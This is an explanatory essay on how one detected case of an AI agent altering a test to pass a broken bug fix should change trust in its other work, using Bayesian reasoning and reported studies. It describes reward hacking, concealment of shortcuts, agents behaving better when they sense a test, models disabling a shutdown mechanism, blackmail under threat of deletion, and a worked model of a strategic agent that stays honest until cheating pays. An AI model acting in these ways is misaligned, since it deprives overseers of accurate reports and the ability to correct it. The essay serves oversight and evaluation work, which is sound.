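# How one detected act of cheating should change trust in an AI system's past outputs

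## What is at stake when a trusted system is caught once

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Companies give agents more work than anyone has time to check piece by piece, and they come to trust an agent mostly because its earlier work has caused no problems. Suppose an agent has submitted 1,000 bug fixes to a software company. The company accepted each fix when the program passed its tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program and compare the result with the right answer. Then a reviewer examines one of the fixes and finds that the agent left the bug in place and changed the test so that the broken program passed.

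The company now knows that the agent cheated on one repair. The other 999 repairs have not changed, but the company has less reason to rely on them. It relied on them because of the agent's *track record*, the set of past outputs on which present trust in a system is based. Some of the repairs run in products that customers use, and later work builds on others. Redoing all of them could cost more than the agent saved, but leaving them alone could keep an unknown number of faults in use, each hidden by a passing test.

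The stakes are higher when good and bad work look alike. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives AI safety and security research as an example of a field where success is hard to verify and successful cheating is therefore especially dangerous. Cheating can also ruin the tests people use to decide what a model is fit for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same suite of software tasks, and did not regard the results as a robust measure of what the model could do.

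### What counts as cheating

*Cheating* means appearing to succeed by a route that the task forbids or that its setter did not mean to allow, whether or not the system intended to deceive. This definition leaves out the system's intent, following the practice of government evaluators. CAISI's *Background*, part of a 2025 study by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues that breaching the evaluator's intent spoils a measurement, whatever the model understood. AISI likewise applies the label without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. The software company is in a similar position, because a program that passes only because the agent altered the test is still broken, even if the agent merely misread its instructions. The agent's intent matters again when the company tries to predict what it did elsewhere.

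Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the CAISI study, sort cheating into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets the answer from information it should not have been able to access. In *grader gaming*, the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring and scores well without doing the intended task.

CAISI found both solution contamination and grader gaming in its own tests. In one case of solution contamination, OpenAI's o3 was taking SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to repair real past faults in public software. It went online, fetched a later version of the software that already contained the repair, and read the repair. In another, GPT-5 had to solve hacking puzzles whose answer is a secret string, and it found the string in an online walkthrough and submitted it. In one case of grader gaming, o4-mini had to repair a program in which a built-in check was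 failing, and it disabled the check. In another, GPT-4o had to crash a server through one particular security flaw, but it sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted that as success.

The altered test in the company's repair was a successful attempt at grader gaming. CAISI saw the same kind of attempt on a set of 498 repair tasks, where most of the five models it examined edited the test code once or twice and o4-mini did so on eight tasks. The edits did not raise their scores because CAISI's scoring system restored the original tests before grading, a safeguard the software company lacked.

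A *tainted output* is a past output that a system obtained by cheating, whether or not anyone has noticed. Failed attempts, like those edits, do not taint an output. Published figures on cheating vary so much partly because AISI counts attempts, while Hamin and Edelman give the share of runs in which cheating produced a successful solution. They found this in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs for each type of cheating on two public benchmarks, and in 4.8% of runs on an internal set of hacking tasks where several models had found the same loopholes. These figures are all lower bounds, drawn from a search of old transcripts, the stored records of what the models wrote and did.

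### Two rules that are too simple

People who learn of a case like the company's tend to apply one of two rules. The severe one is that one lie discredits everything, which courts once expressed in the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything". Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a softer and more recent version, that cheating on small matters is a warning about large ones. The severe rule cannot always be right, because it would make the company discard repairs that any competent engineer could test and find sound.

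Under the lenient rule, people treat the lapse as an isolated incident, correct the one repair, and carry on. This rule cannot be right in general either, because a long run of cheating looks exactly like a single lapse when someone first notices one case of it.

The severe rule has another problem. AISI reports that every model in its analysis attempted to cheat some of the time, so a company that looked hard enough and applied the rule consistently might have no AI system left whose work it could use. The company needs a way to judge how much one discovery should lower its trust, which will differ from case to case.

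### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a standard method for this. The *odds* of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. When new evidence comes in, Bayes' rule gives the new odds by a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

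The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and, however striking it seems, does not change the probability of the hypothesis.

Suppose the company runs an automated monitor over the agent's transcripts, and the monitor flags one output as cheating. Suppose also that systems of this kind cheat on 1% of such tasks, and that the monitor flags 80% of the outputs that involve cheating and 2% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 outputs, about 10 involve cheating, and the monitor flags 8 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 990 honest ones, so only 8 of the 28 flags are correct. The flag therefore raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 29%, but it is still more likely than not to be a false alarm.

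In this example, the 1% is the *base rate*, how often systems of this kind cheat. The 80% is the *detection rate*, the share of actual cheating that the checks catch. The 2% is the *false alarm rate*, the share of honest work that the checks wrongly flag. Doctors use the same quantities when they screen patients for a disease, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the likelihood ratio of a positive test as the true positive rate (here, the detection rate) divided by the false positive rate (the false alarm rate).

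When cheating is rare, the false alarm rate has the most influence on how likely a flag is to be correct. If the monitor caught every case of cheating, the probability that a flagged output involved cheating would rise only from 29% to 34%. If it kept its detection rate of 80% and cut its false alarms from 2% to 0.2%, that probability would rise to 80%. The detection rate matters more for unflagged outputs, since at 80% the monitor misses two of the ten that involved cheating. Improving and measuring these rates takes work. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand.

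The base rate can change the answer just as much, and it differs widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports how often agents cheated in test runs of ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models from November 2026, the rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If those were the base rates for the company's repairs, the same monitor's flag would mean a 24% probability of cheating for Astra, 78% for Neon and 90% for Hydrogen.

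The company should be wary of borrowing such a figure, because the rate of cheating depends on the task as well as the model. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. For everyday work, Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on them, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases. A base rate from tasks unlike the company's own is a rough starting point, and the company should replace it when it has a better estimate.

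The reviewer has read the change to the test, so a false alarm is much less of a worry than it would be with a monitor's flag. But the rule applies to any hypothesis, so the company can use it to assess whether one repair involved cheating and, with different figures, what sort of agent it has been relying on.

### Why a verified output keeps its standing

The discovery of cheating should reduce the company's trust in some of the thousand repairs more than in others. A *verified output* is a past output whose correctness somebody has checked without having to trust the system. If an engineer reproduced the original fault, installed the agent's repair and saw the fault disappear, the company's confidence in that repair rests on what the engineer saw.

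The agent's honesty bears on the soundness of a repair because honest agents deliver sound repairs more often. While nobody has looked at the repair, the agent's character is a useful stand-in for its quality. Once somebody has looked, the stand-in has little or nothing left to add. In the language of probability, the check *screens off* the author:

P(sound, given that it passed the check and its author has cheated elsewhere) = P(sound, given that it passed the check)

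The equation holds exactly only if the check is conclusive, and real checks miss some faults. Suppose the discovery raises the company's estimate of the chance of a fault in a typical unexamined repair from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Now suppose a repair has also passed an independent check, which 99% of sound repairs and 2% of faulty ones pass. Passing multiplies the odds that the repair is sound by about 50, so the chance of a fault in it was about 1 in 4,900 before the discovery and is about 1 in 450 afterwards. Even after the discovery, the checked repair is safer than an unchecked one was before it.

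All of this depends on the check being independent of the agent, and the safest check is one that the agent could neither alter nor foresee. The company may therefore have fewer verified outputs than it supposed. Its ordinary tests do not qualify by themselves, because the agent could edit them. The agent's own assurances do not qualify either, because AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked. Even a test that the agent could read but not change can be unreliable. CAISI notes that coding agents in training have written the values a test looks for directly into the program, which then passes but does nothing useful with any other input. When an agent shapes its work to the check, faulty work is more likely to pass, so the agent's character matters again.

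An output can also pass verification but be poor evidence of the system's ability, because the system cheated to produce it. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a benchmark of program repairs. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A company that only wanted a working program can keep a copied repair that works, but the repair is not evidence that the model can fix a fault nobody has solved before.

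### The questions in order

The doubt is therefore mainly about the repairs that nobody has independently checked, and how serious it is depends on several things the company does not yet know. What did the agent do in the repair that the reviewer opened, and was it cheating? If it was, how much should one case change the company's view of the agent? How many other cases did the checks miss? Does altering a test make it more likely that the agent also cheated on quite different work, such as a written report? The company also has to decide how far back the review should reach, especially if it has changed model versions (a version is a fixed set of trained weights) during that time. It has to decide how many old repairs its engineers should recheck, how to choose them, and what to do with work that it still depends on and can no longer check.

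## Establishing what the flagged act was

Several accounts of the agent are consistent with the altered test, and each implies something different about the other 999 repairs. Before the company applies Bayes' rule to the agent as a whole, it has to work out which account is true, or at least how probable each one is.

The reviewer may have raised a *false alarm*. Tests are sometimes wrong, and an agent that corrects a wrong test while repairing a program has done its job. The agent may have made an *honest mistake*, doing something forbidden without realising it was forbidden, perhaps because somebody told it to "make the tests pass" and it took this literally. It may have taken an *open shortcut*, knowing the company would object but leaving the change in plain view. Or it may have taken a *hidden shortcut* and tried to keep the company from noticing, for instance by reporting that it had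 repaired the fault.

An honest mistake still counts as cheating, but the right explanation of the flagged act determines what the company should expect from the rest of the agent's work. A false alarm gives the company no reason to doubt the other repairs. A misread instruction could have spoiled hundreds of them, since the agent may have misread it every time, but the company can find those repairs by searching for the instruction. Shortcuts that the agent took openly are probably most common where an honest repair was laborious. Shortcuts that it hid could be anywhere it had a chance to escape notice, and its own reports are a poor guide to where that was.

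### Ruling out a false alarm

The reviewer has already ruled out a false alarm for the altered test, because the fault is still in the program. False alarms become possible again when the company runs a monitor over the other 999 transcripts. At the rates assumed earlier, only 8 of every 28 flags, or about 29%, would be correct.

Those invented rates are not unusually pessimistic. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI auditor that looks for customers who train a model further to make it harmful. The auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful training jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. If a cheating monitor had the same rates and 1% of outputs were tainted, about 36% of its flags would be correct. That is slightly better than 29% because the monitor would raise half as many false alarms, though it would miss nearly half of the cheating.

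A second review makes flags much more reliable. Suppose an engineer reads the 28 flagged transcripts and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. About 7 correct flags and 2 false ones remain, so a confirmed flag is right about 78% of the time. This improvement depends on the engineer and the monitor making different errors. An engineer who mostly reads the monitor's explanation of each flag will tend to accept the same false alarms.

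The company should measure the false alarm rate on its own work, because small choices in the set-up can change the results. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one fixed set of model answers several times, varying the AI judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. The share that counted as misaligned (roughly, harmful or contrary to what the developer intended) ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Even high agreement with human judges does not guarantee reliable results. Gupta and colleagues also audited DeceptionBench, a test of deception with a reported human agreement of 97.1%, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to judge an answer.

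### Investigating the cause

Once the company knows that an act was cheating, it still has to find out why the agent did it. *Model forensics*, a method researchers set out in 2026, is an attempt to answer that question systematically. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay arguing for the method, divides bad actions into mistakes and misalignment. An action is a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and proceeded anyway. By that definition, open and hidden shortcuts are both misalignment.

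Words such as "knew" are risky here because a language model may not have stable motives like a person's. The essay therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. On this view, calling a shortcut "knowing" means making a testable prediction about how the model will behave when its circumstances change.

*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, describes six practice cases, each a simulated work setting in which AI agents do something worrying. The investigators first read the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering, and collect possible explanations for the behavior. They then change the prompt or the setting and rerun the task to see which explanations hold up. Nobody knows the true cause in these cases, so the investigators look for independent experiments that support the same conclusion.

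The written reasoning can suggest explanations, but it cannot confirm them. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a fundraising email to improve and let it discover that the firm's main client was using the product for mass surveillance. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, the rate fell to 35%, a drop roughly three times as large as any other single change produced. Yet when the model had to justify its edits, ethics was not the reason it gave most often.

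Reruns can mislead too. A change to one part of a prompt may accidentally alter something else, and a strong cause can mask a weaker one. In the fundraising experiment, moving the firm from Myanmar to Sweden made almost no difference until the researchers removed several stronger influences.

The software company could apply the method to its altered test. It would restore the files to their state when the agent began, then rerun the task many times in several versions. One version would explicitly forbid changing the tests. If the agent then left them alone, that would make it more likely that the agent had misread its original instructions, although one that had knowingly cheated might also obey an explicit rule. Another version would make the honest repair much easier. This should reduce cheating by an agent that was avoiding work, but should not affect one that had misunderstood its instructions.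 The company could also vary who the cheating would affect, since Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped most of its cheating on puzzles when it played against a person.

All of this depends on good records. According to the essay, the minimum is the full transcript and a snapshot of the files the agent was working on. Even with both, a rerun may differ from the original if the agent used a live outside service, such as a website that has since changed.

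Tools that read a model's internal activity do not yet replace reruns. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three such tools on a large collection of odd behaviours. An AI predictor read a transcript and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers had already checked this by making each edit and sampling the model's responses. Predictors with access to one of the tools did no better than those with only the transcript.

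Most of the behaviours were simpler than cheating, such as coding errors, and the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones. For now, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. A customer who can rerun a model but cannot look inside it is therefore at less of a disadvantage than one might expect.

### Laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking

One of the practice cases closely resembles the altered test. The investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the Kimi series, to improve a software library's type checking, which automatically checks that each piece of data is of the kind the program expects. The model had to install a hook, a small program that runs the type checker whenever somebody submits a change, and then submit a file of its own. The library already contained many type errors, so the hook blocked the submission. The model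 could either fix all the errors first or violate its instructions by using a workaround to submit the file. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

In its written reasoning, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators therefore considered whether the model was avoiding effort or sincerely believed that the errors were better left alone.

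If the model was avoiding effort, it should have used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix. Its use of the workaround fell smoothly as the investigators reduced the number of errors. If the model sincerely believed the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when the investigators described the situation in the third person, but it never did.

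The investigators then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove of the workaround. They expected a model that knew this to hide what it had done, so they let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. If the model was hiding workarounds, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest repair, but the investigators saw no such pattern.

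The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they warned that they could easily be wrong. The model may have recognised that it was in a test. It may not have understood what the choice of review implied, or the investigators may have designed the choice badly. It may also have been willing to cut a corner but unwilling to cover it up. In that last case, the test would show that the model did not hide the workaround, but not whether it knowingly broke its instructions.

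The company can estimate how much a clean result of this kind should reassure it. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent hides its shortcuts. It runs a similar test, which would expose an agent that hides them half the time and would never flag one that doesn't. A clean result halves the odds from 1:4 to 1:8, so the probability falls only to 11%. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* takes a similar view of attempts to clear a model by searching for bad behaviour and finding none. Santos-Grueiro (2026) analyses the problem formally in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* and concludes that good behaviour in tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model is aligned.

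The number of reruns also matters. If an agent cheats on a task 13% of the time, ten reruns have about a 25% chance of showing no cheating. With thirty reruns, the chance falls to about 1.5%. A developer's report that the problem did not recur in a few reruns is therefore very weak evidence that the cheating was a one-off.

### Alarming acts with innocent causes

Kimi's workaround was deliberate, but investigators have traced many other alarming acts to confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases with benign explanations. In one, testers inserted false and defamatory claims about Anthropic into search results given to the company's Claude Opus 4.5, and the model responded by fabricating search results. This looked like deception, but a closer look showed that the model had misclassified the inserted text as a *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody plants instructions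 in material that a model will read. It had been trained to ignore such attacks.

In another case, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions told them to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this to the models' uncertainty about whether to finish the problems or permit the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. An observer could easily mistake the behaviour for self-preservation, and Gupta and colleagues cite the case as an example of what goes wrong when researchers infer a human-like motive without testing simpler explanations.

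An innocent explanation may explain only part of the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a simulation where it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed a prompt line that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. The line accounts for most of the blackmail, but the remaining 18% needs another explanation. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

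The listed case most like the company's also involves Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics, and it could measure its progress on a set of problems. It often tailored the prompt to those problems, which raised the score without improving GPT-3.5's general ability. When the investigators made Kimi K2 Thinking write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped tailoring the prompt. They attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement.

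That conclusion is less secure than the one about the shutdown mechanism. A request to record the risk may help a careless model notice what it is doing, but it also signals that somebody cares about the risk and may check, so a *strategic agent*, one that cheats only when it expects not to be caught, would probably have stopped too.

The company cannot use the list to estimate how often alarming acts are innocent, because the list includes only cases with a benign explanation. *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. So if the company's agent runs on a recent and capable model, the company should give more weight to the possibility that the agent knowingly took a shortcut than the ten cases alone would suggest.

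### Why concealment matters more than the act

The altered test does little to distinguish a mistake from a knowing shortcut, because either could have produced it. Concealment is much better evidence of a knowing shortcut, because an agent that believes a change is permitted has no reason to hide it.

Suppose the company has not yet read the agent's summary of the repair and considers a mistake and a knowing shortcut equally likely. Suppose also that an agent omits the altered test from its summary in 60% of knowing shortcuts and, through carelessness, in 10% of mistakes. If the summary omits the test, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the probability of a knowing shortcut rises from 50% to 86%. A false statement would be stronger evidence than an omission. If an agent would claim to have left the tests alone in 30% of knowing shortcuts and 1% of mistakes, that claim would raise the probability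 from 50% to 97%.

Concealment also makes the company's other records less informative. If the agent takes its shortcuts openly, the company can search the other 999 summaries for altered tests and has good reason to be reassured if it finds none. If the agent hides its shortcuts, the summaries would look clean whether or not it had cheated again. Months without a complaint are likewise much less reassuring if the agent was hiding problems that would otherwise have been noticed.

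An omission still does not prove that the agent was hiding the act. AISI found that models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so the omission may reflect a general habit of poor reporting. An agent's account of its own motives is also unreliable. In one experiment in *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2 Thinking could read a secret number from a file when it was supposed to work the number out. When the researchers continued the session and asked whether reading the file had been legitimate, the answer was yes 80% of the time. When they asked about the same conduct in the third person, the answer was never yes. If they had asked only the first question, they might have concluded that the model had misunderstood the rules.

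The company will learn more from acts that are hard to explain except as concealment, such as deleting a log or sending a change to a reviewer who never looks at the tests. Even these need a comparison, like the one the investigators made with Kimi's choice of review. An agent that deletes its logs after every task is probably tidying up, but it is much more likely to be hiding something if it deletes them mainly after altering a test.

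### Evidence that will persuade other people

Even if the company is satisfied that it knows the cause, it may still have to convince the agent's developer or its own customers. A developer that catches a model in the middle of a deliberate harmful act generally has strong evidence, and can justify responses that suspicion alone would not. Other kinds of evidence may have less effect.

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025) that people will take strong action only on evidence that rests at least partly on behaviour they can understand. Greenblatt imagines a tool that reads a model's internal state and indicates that an action would have very bad consequences and is unlikely to be an accident. Human experts cannot see what is wrong with the action, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the tool's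 finding would move the relevant people to act, however well theory and experiment supported the tool. Such tools could still lead investigators to bad behaviour they would otherwise have missed, and could lend some support to one interpretation of it.

Some readers who replied to *To be legible* expected people to take internal evidence more seriously over time. One thought this would happen once the evidence had matched visible misconduct. Greenblatt partly agreed, but suspected it would take many cases in models that people were using. Another reader compared the tools to recordings of brain activity, which doctors sometimes act on before a patient has symptoms.

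Readers also disagreed about whether shocking behaviour persuades anyone. One recalled that Google's Gemini had told a user to kill himself, and thought the news coverage had changed little. Another replied that policy staff in Europe cite the incident when arguing for holding AI companies accountable, and the first reader conceded the point.

Greenblatt's argument is about what will convince people, but behaviour that convinces them may still mislead them about its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that "behavior underdetermines motivation", meaning that many motives can produce the same act, including some that no person would have. The essay predicts that sceptics will demand a lot of evidence before they accept that a model is misaligned, and calls this reasonable given how many alarms have had innocent causes. It also predicts that a capable misaligned model will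 choose to misbehave when it has a plausible excuse, which would make the true cases the hardest to prove.

Reruns partly meet both demands, because they show behaviour that an outsider can follow. If the company can show that the agent altered the test in 13 of 100 reruns, but in only 2 of 100 when the honest repair was easy, and that it never mentioned the change in its summaries, a customer could see that a misread instruction would not easily explain these results, even without knowing how language models work.

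The company needs less evidence to start checking its own repairs than to convince a sceptical developer. Suppose that, after investigating, it puts the probability of an honest mistake at 15%, an open shortcut at 60% and a hidden one at 25%. It can use all three probabilities to judge the agent without settling on one explanation, and the 25% chance of concealment may be reason enough to start checking old repairs.

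## How far one act should move belief about the system

Once the company accepts that the agent cheated, it has to decide what kind of agent it has been relying on. Two of its engineers could agree on every fact about the altered test and still reach very different conclusions, because they started with different ideas of what agents can be like. One might double a very small estimate of how likely the agent is to cheat and carry on, while the other might begin to suspect that the agent behaves well only when someone is watching.

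Suppose engineers had independently checked 500 of the 1,000 repairs and found no cheating, then found the altered test in the next one. That leaves 499 repairs unchecked. Suppose also, for now, that these checks catch all cheating and raise no false alarms.

### Cheating as a single unknown rate

The simplest approach is to assume that the agent cheats at a fixed but unknown rate and that each task is independent of the others. Statisticians often describe a belief about such a rate with a *Beta distribution*, whose two numbers work like counts of imaginary past cases. A company that starts with Beta(1, 99) is roughly as sure of the rate as if it had seen one case of cheating and 99 honest tasks. Its estimate of the rate is 1 in 100, or 1%.

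To update the estimate, the company adds the real cases to the tally:

after 500 clean checks: 1 ÷ (1 + 599) ≈ 0.17%

after the altered test: 2 ÷ (2 + 599) ≈ 0.33%

The discovery doubles the estimated rate, but it is still only a third of the 1% the company started with. The expected number of tainted repairs among the 499 unchecked ones rises from 0.8 to 1.7. An engineer who thinks this way will probably want to check a few more repairs but has no reason to panic.

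One act can raise the estimate by much more or much less than double. The more an observer believes that agents differ from one another, the more they can learn from one act about what this agent is like. With Beta(10, 990), the company also starts at 1% but is much surer of that figure. Over the same 501 checks, the one act raises its estimate only from 0.67% to 0.73%. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), the company still starts at 1%, but it thinks that most agents almost never cheat and a few cheat a lot. The act then raises its estimate elevenfold, from 0.02% to 0.22%.

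### Three kinds of agent

Economists who study reputation usually make those differences explicit by assuming that the observer does not know which of several *types* of player it is dealing with. The company needs only three types. An honest agent cheats only by accident, in 0.01% of checked tasks. An opportunist cheats whenever it is convenient, in 2% of tasks, whether or not anyone is checking. A strategic agent cheats in only 0.1% of checked tasks, when it misjudges the risk of being caught.

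Suppose that, before seeing any of the agent's work, the company gives these types probabilities of 89%, 10% and 1%. It multiplies each probability by the chance that an agent of that type would pass 500 checks, which is (1 − rate)⁵⁰⁰. It then multiplies each result by the chance that the agent would cheat on the next checked task. After each step, it rescales the three results so that they add to 100%.

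| | Honest | Opportunist | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of passing 500 checks | 95% | 0.004% | 61% |
| Probability after 500 clean checks | 99.3% | 0.0005% | 0.7% |
| Chance of cheating on the next check | 0.01% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Probability after the altered test | 93.2% | 0.1% | 6.7% |

The 500 clean checks had almost ruled out the opportunist, the obvious explanation for the altered test, because an agent that cheats in 2% of tasks would be extremely unlikely to pass them all. The altered test is 200 times as probable from an opportunist as from an honest agent, but it raises the probability that the agent is an opportunist to only about 0.1%.

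The probability of the strategic agent rises much more, from about 0.7% to about 7%. A strategic agent is only ten times as likely as an honest one to produce the altered test, but the clean checks had done little to rule it out. Its odds against the honest agent therefore go from 1:140 to 1:14.

A 7% chance that the agent is strategic could matter a great deal for the unchecked repairs. If a strategic agent cheats in 20% of the tasks that it expects nobody to check, the discovery raises the expected number of tainted repairs among the 499 from 0.8 to 6.7, compared with a rise from 0.8 to 1.7 in the single-rate calculation. The average of 6.7 is a little misleading, because the company has a 93% chance of finding hardly any tainted repairs and a 7% chance of finding about a hundred.

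The timing of the discovery also matters a lot. If the engineers had found the altered test in the first repair they checked, the probability that the agent was an opportunist would have been 95%. If they had found it after 100 clean checks, the probability would have been 73%, and after 200 it would have been 27%. A long clean record therefore makes ordinary carelessness about rules a less likely explanation, but the agent may still have been careful only under observation.

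The calculation so far treats the altered test only as an act of cheating. If the company later establishes that the agent hid the change, it can add that as further evidence. If concealment is nine times as probable when a strategic agent cheats as when either of the other two types does, the probability that the agent is strategic would rise from 7% to about 39%.

### If an honest agent never slips

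The result depends heavily on how often an honest agent slips, which nobody can determine from 500 clean checks. Although this rate is small, setting it to exactly zero means an honest agent could never have produced the altered test, so the probability that the agent is honest falls from 99% to zero. The probability that it is strategic becomes 98.7%, and the probability that it is an opportunist becomes 1.3%.

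No number of good repairs by the agent afterwards could undo that conclusion, because each update would multiply a probability of honesty that is already zero. This is the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" in mathematical form. The maxim holds if and only if honest agents never commit the act in question.

Less extreme assumptions also change the answer. If an honest agent slips in 0.001% of checked tasks instead of 0.01%, the probability that the agent is strategic rises to 40% instead of 7%. If an honest agent slips in 0.1% of them, as often as a strategic agent does, the altered test does not help distinguish the two, and the probability stays at about 1%. An agent with any of these three rates would have a good chance of passing 500 checks.

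The company should at least assume that the slip rate, the chance that a well-meaning agent would do the same thing by mistake, is above zero. AISI found attempted cheating in every model it tested, and even a well-meaning agent can misread an instruction. A more precise estimate has to come from evidence about honest mistakes, such as reruns of the task with clearer instructions. An engineer who is confident that "a good agent would never do that" is claiming that the slip rate is practically zero and should be ready to defend that claim.

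### Why clean checked work is weak evidence against a strategic agent

Each clean check multiplies the odds that the agent is honest rather than strategic by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009. Over 500 clean checks, those odds grow by a factor of only 1.6, while the odds that the agent is honest rather than opportunistic grow by a factor of about 23,000. The company would need roughly 2,600 clean checks to make the strategic agent ten times less likely relative to the honest one. If a strategic agent never misjudged when it was safe to cheat, no number of clean checks would be enough.

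Some recent models behave differently when they have reason to think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

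At Fable 5.2's rates, ten clean runs in a row would have a 48% chance if the model had seen the line and a 1.6% chance if it had not. A customer who saw ten clean runs of a labelled test would have learned very little about unlabelled work. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns one environment. The line may also have reminded the model of the rules, in which case the model was not necessarily working out what it could get away with. The explanation matters less to the company than the gap in rates, because either way the checked work would look better than the rest.

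It is harder to say how common such gaps are. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of which way the behaviour changed or by how much, and the company would need both for its table.

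Checked work can also look unusually good without any strategy by the system if the checked tasks are easier. Thaman (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

The remedy is to check work that the agent did not expect anyone to check. The 499 unchecked repairs would serve if the agent had no reason to think that engineers would return to them. Suppose the engineers check 20 of them and find no cheating. A strategic agent that cheats in 20% of such tasks would have only about a 1% chance of passing, so the probability that the agent is strategic falls from 7% to less than 0.1%. Those 20 checks would be much stronger evidence in the agent's favor than the 500 it may have expected.

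### Telling the truth until a lie pays

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) presents an economic model that can be applied to this sort of behaviour. Someone must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy can make the same promises as a friend, so the adviser can show reliability only through conduct.

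People would soon stop listening to an enemy that lied at every opportunity. The enemy therefore benefits from giving accurate and valuable information for a while, which makes the listener more willing to act on what it says later. It eventually lies when it can gain more from the lie than its reputation is worth.

A small example shows how the choice works. Imagine an agent that gains 1 by cheating on an ordinary repair and 50 by cheating on an unusually valuable one, and that one task in 20 is valuable. It can cheat only once, because the company will stop trusting it afterwards. After each task there is also a 10% chance that the company will replace it. If W is the value of waiting for a valuable task, then

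W = 0.9 × (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × W)

which gives a W of about 15.5. The agent therefore does every ordinary repair honestly, because waiting is worth more than 1, and cheats on the first valuable one, because 50 is worth more than waiting. Until then its record is identical to a friend's. If it learned that the company was about to replace it, waiting would be worth almost nothing and it would cheat on the next repair, however trivial.

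A patient strategic agent would not risk a record of 500 clean repairs on one routine bug. If the agent altered the test where a reviewer was likely to see it, and gained only a little saved effort, the act looks more like a slip or ordinary opportunism than the end of a long deception. The table therefore gives the strategic agent a low rate of cheating on checked tasks. Cheating on something valuable, where the agent had good reason to expect no review, would deserve a much higher likelihood ratio.

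The comparison with Sobel's enemy is also limited, because his enemy has one lasting aim and plans across many encounters, whereas an AI agent may start each task with no memory of the last. An agent can still be strategic in the sense that concerns the company if, within a single task, it behaves differently when it sees signs of a check.

### News that settles the matter

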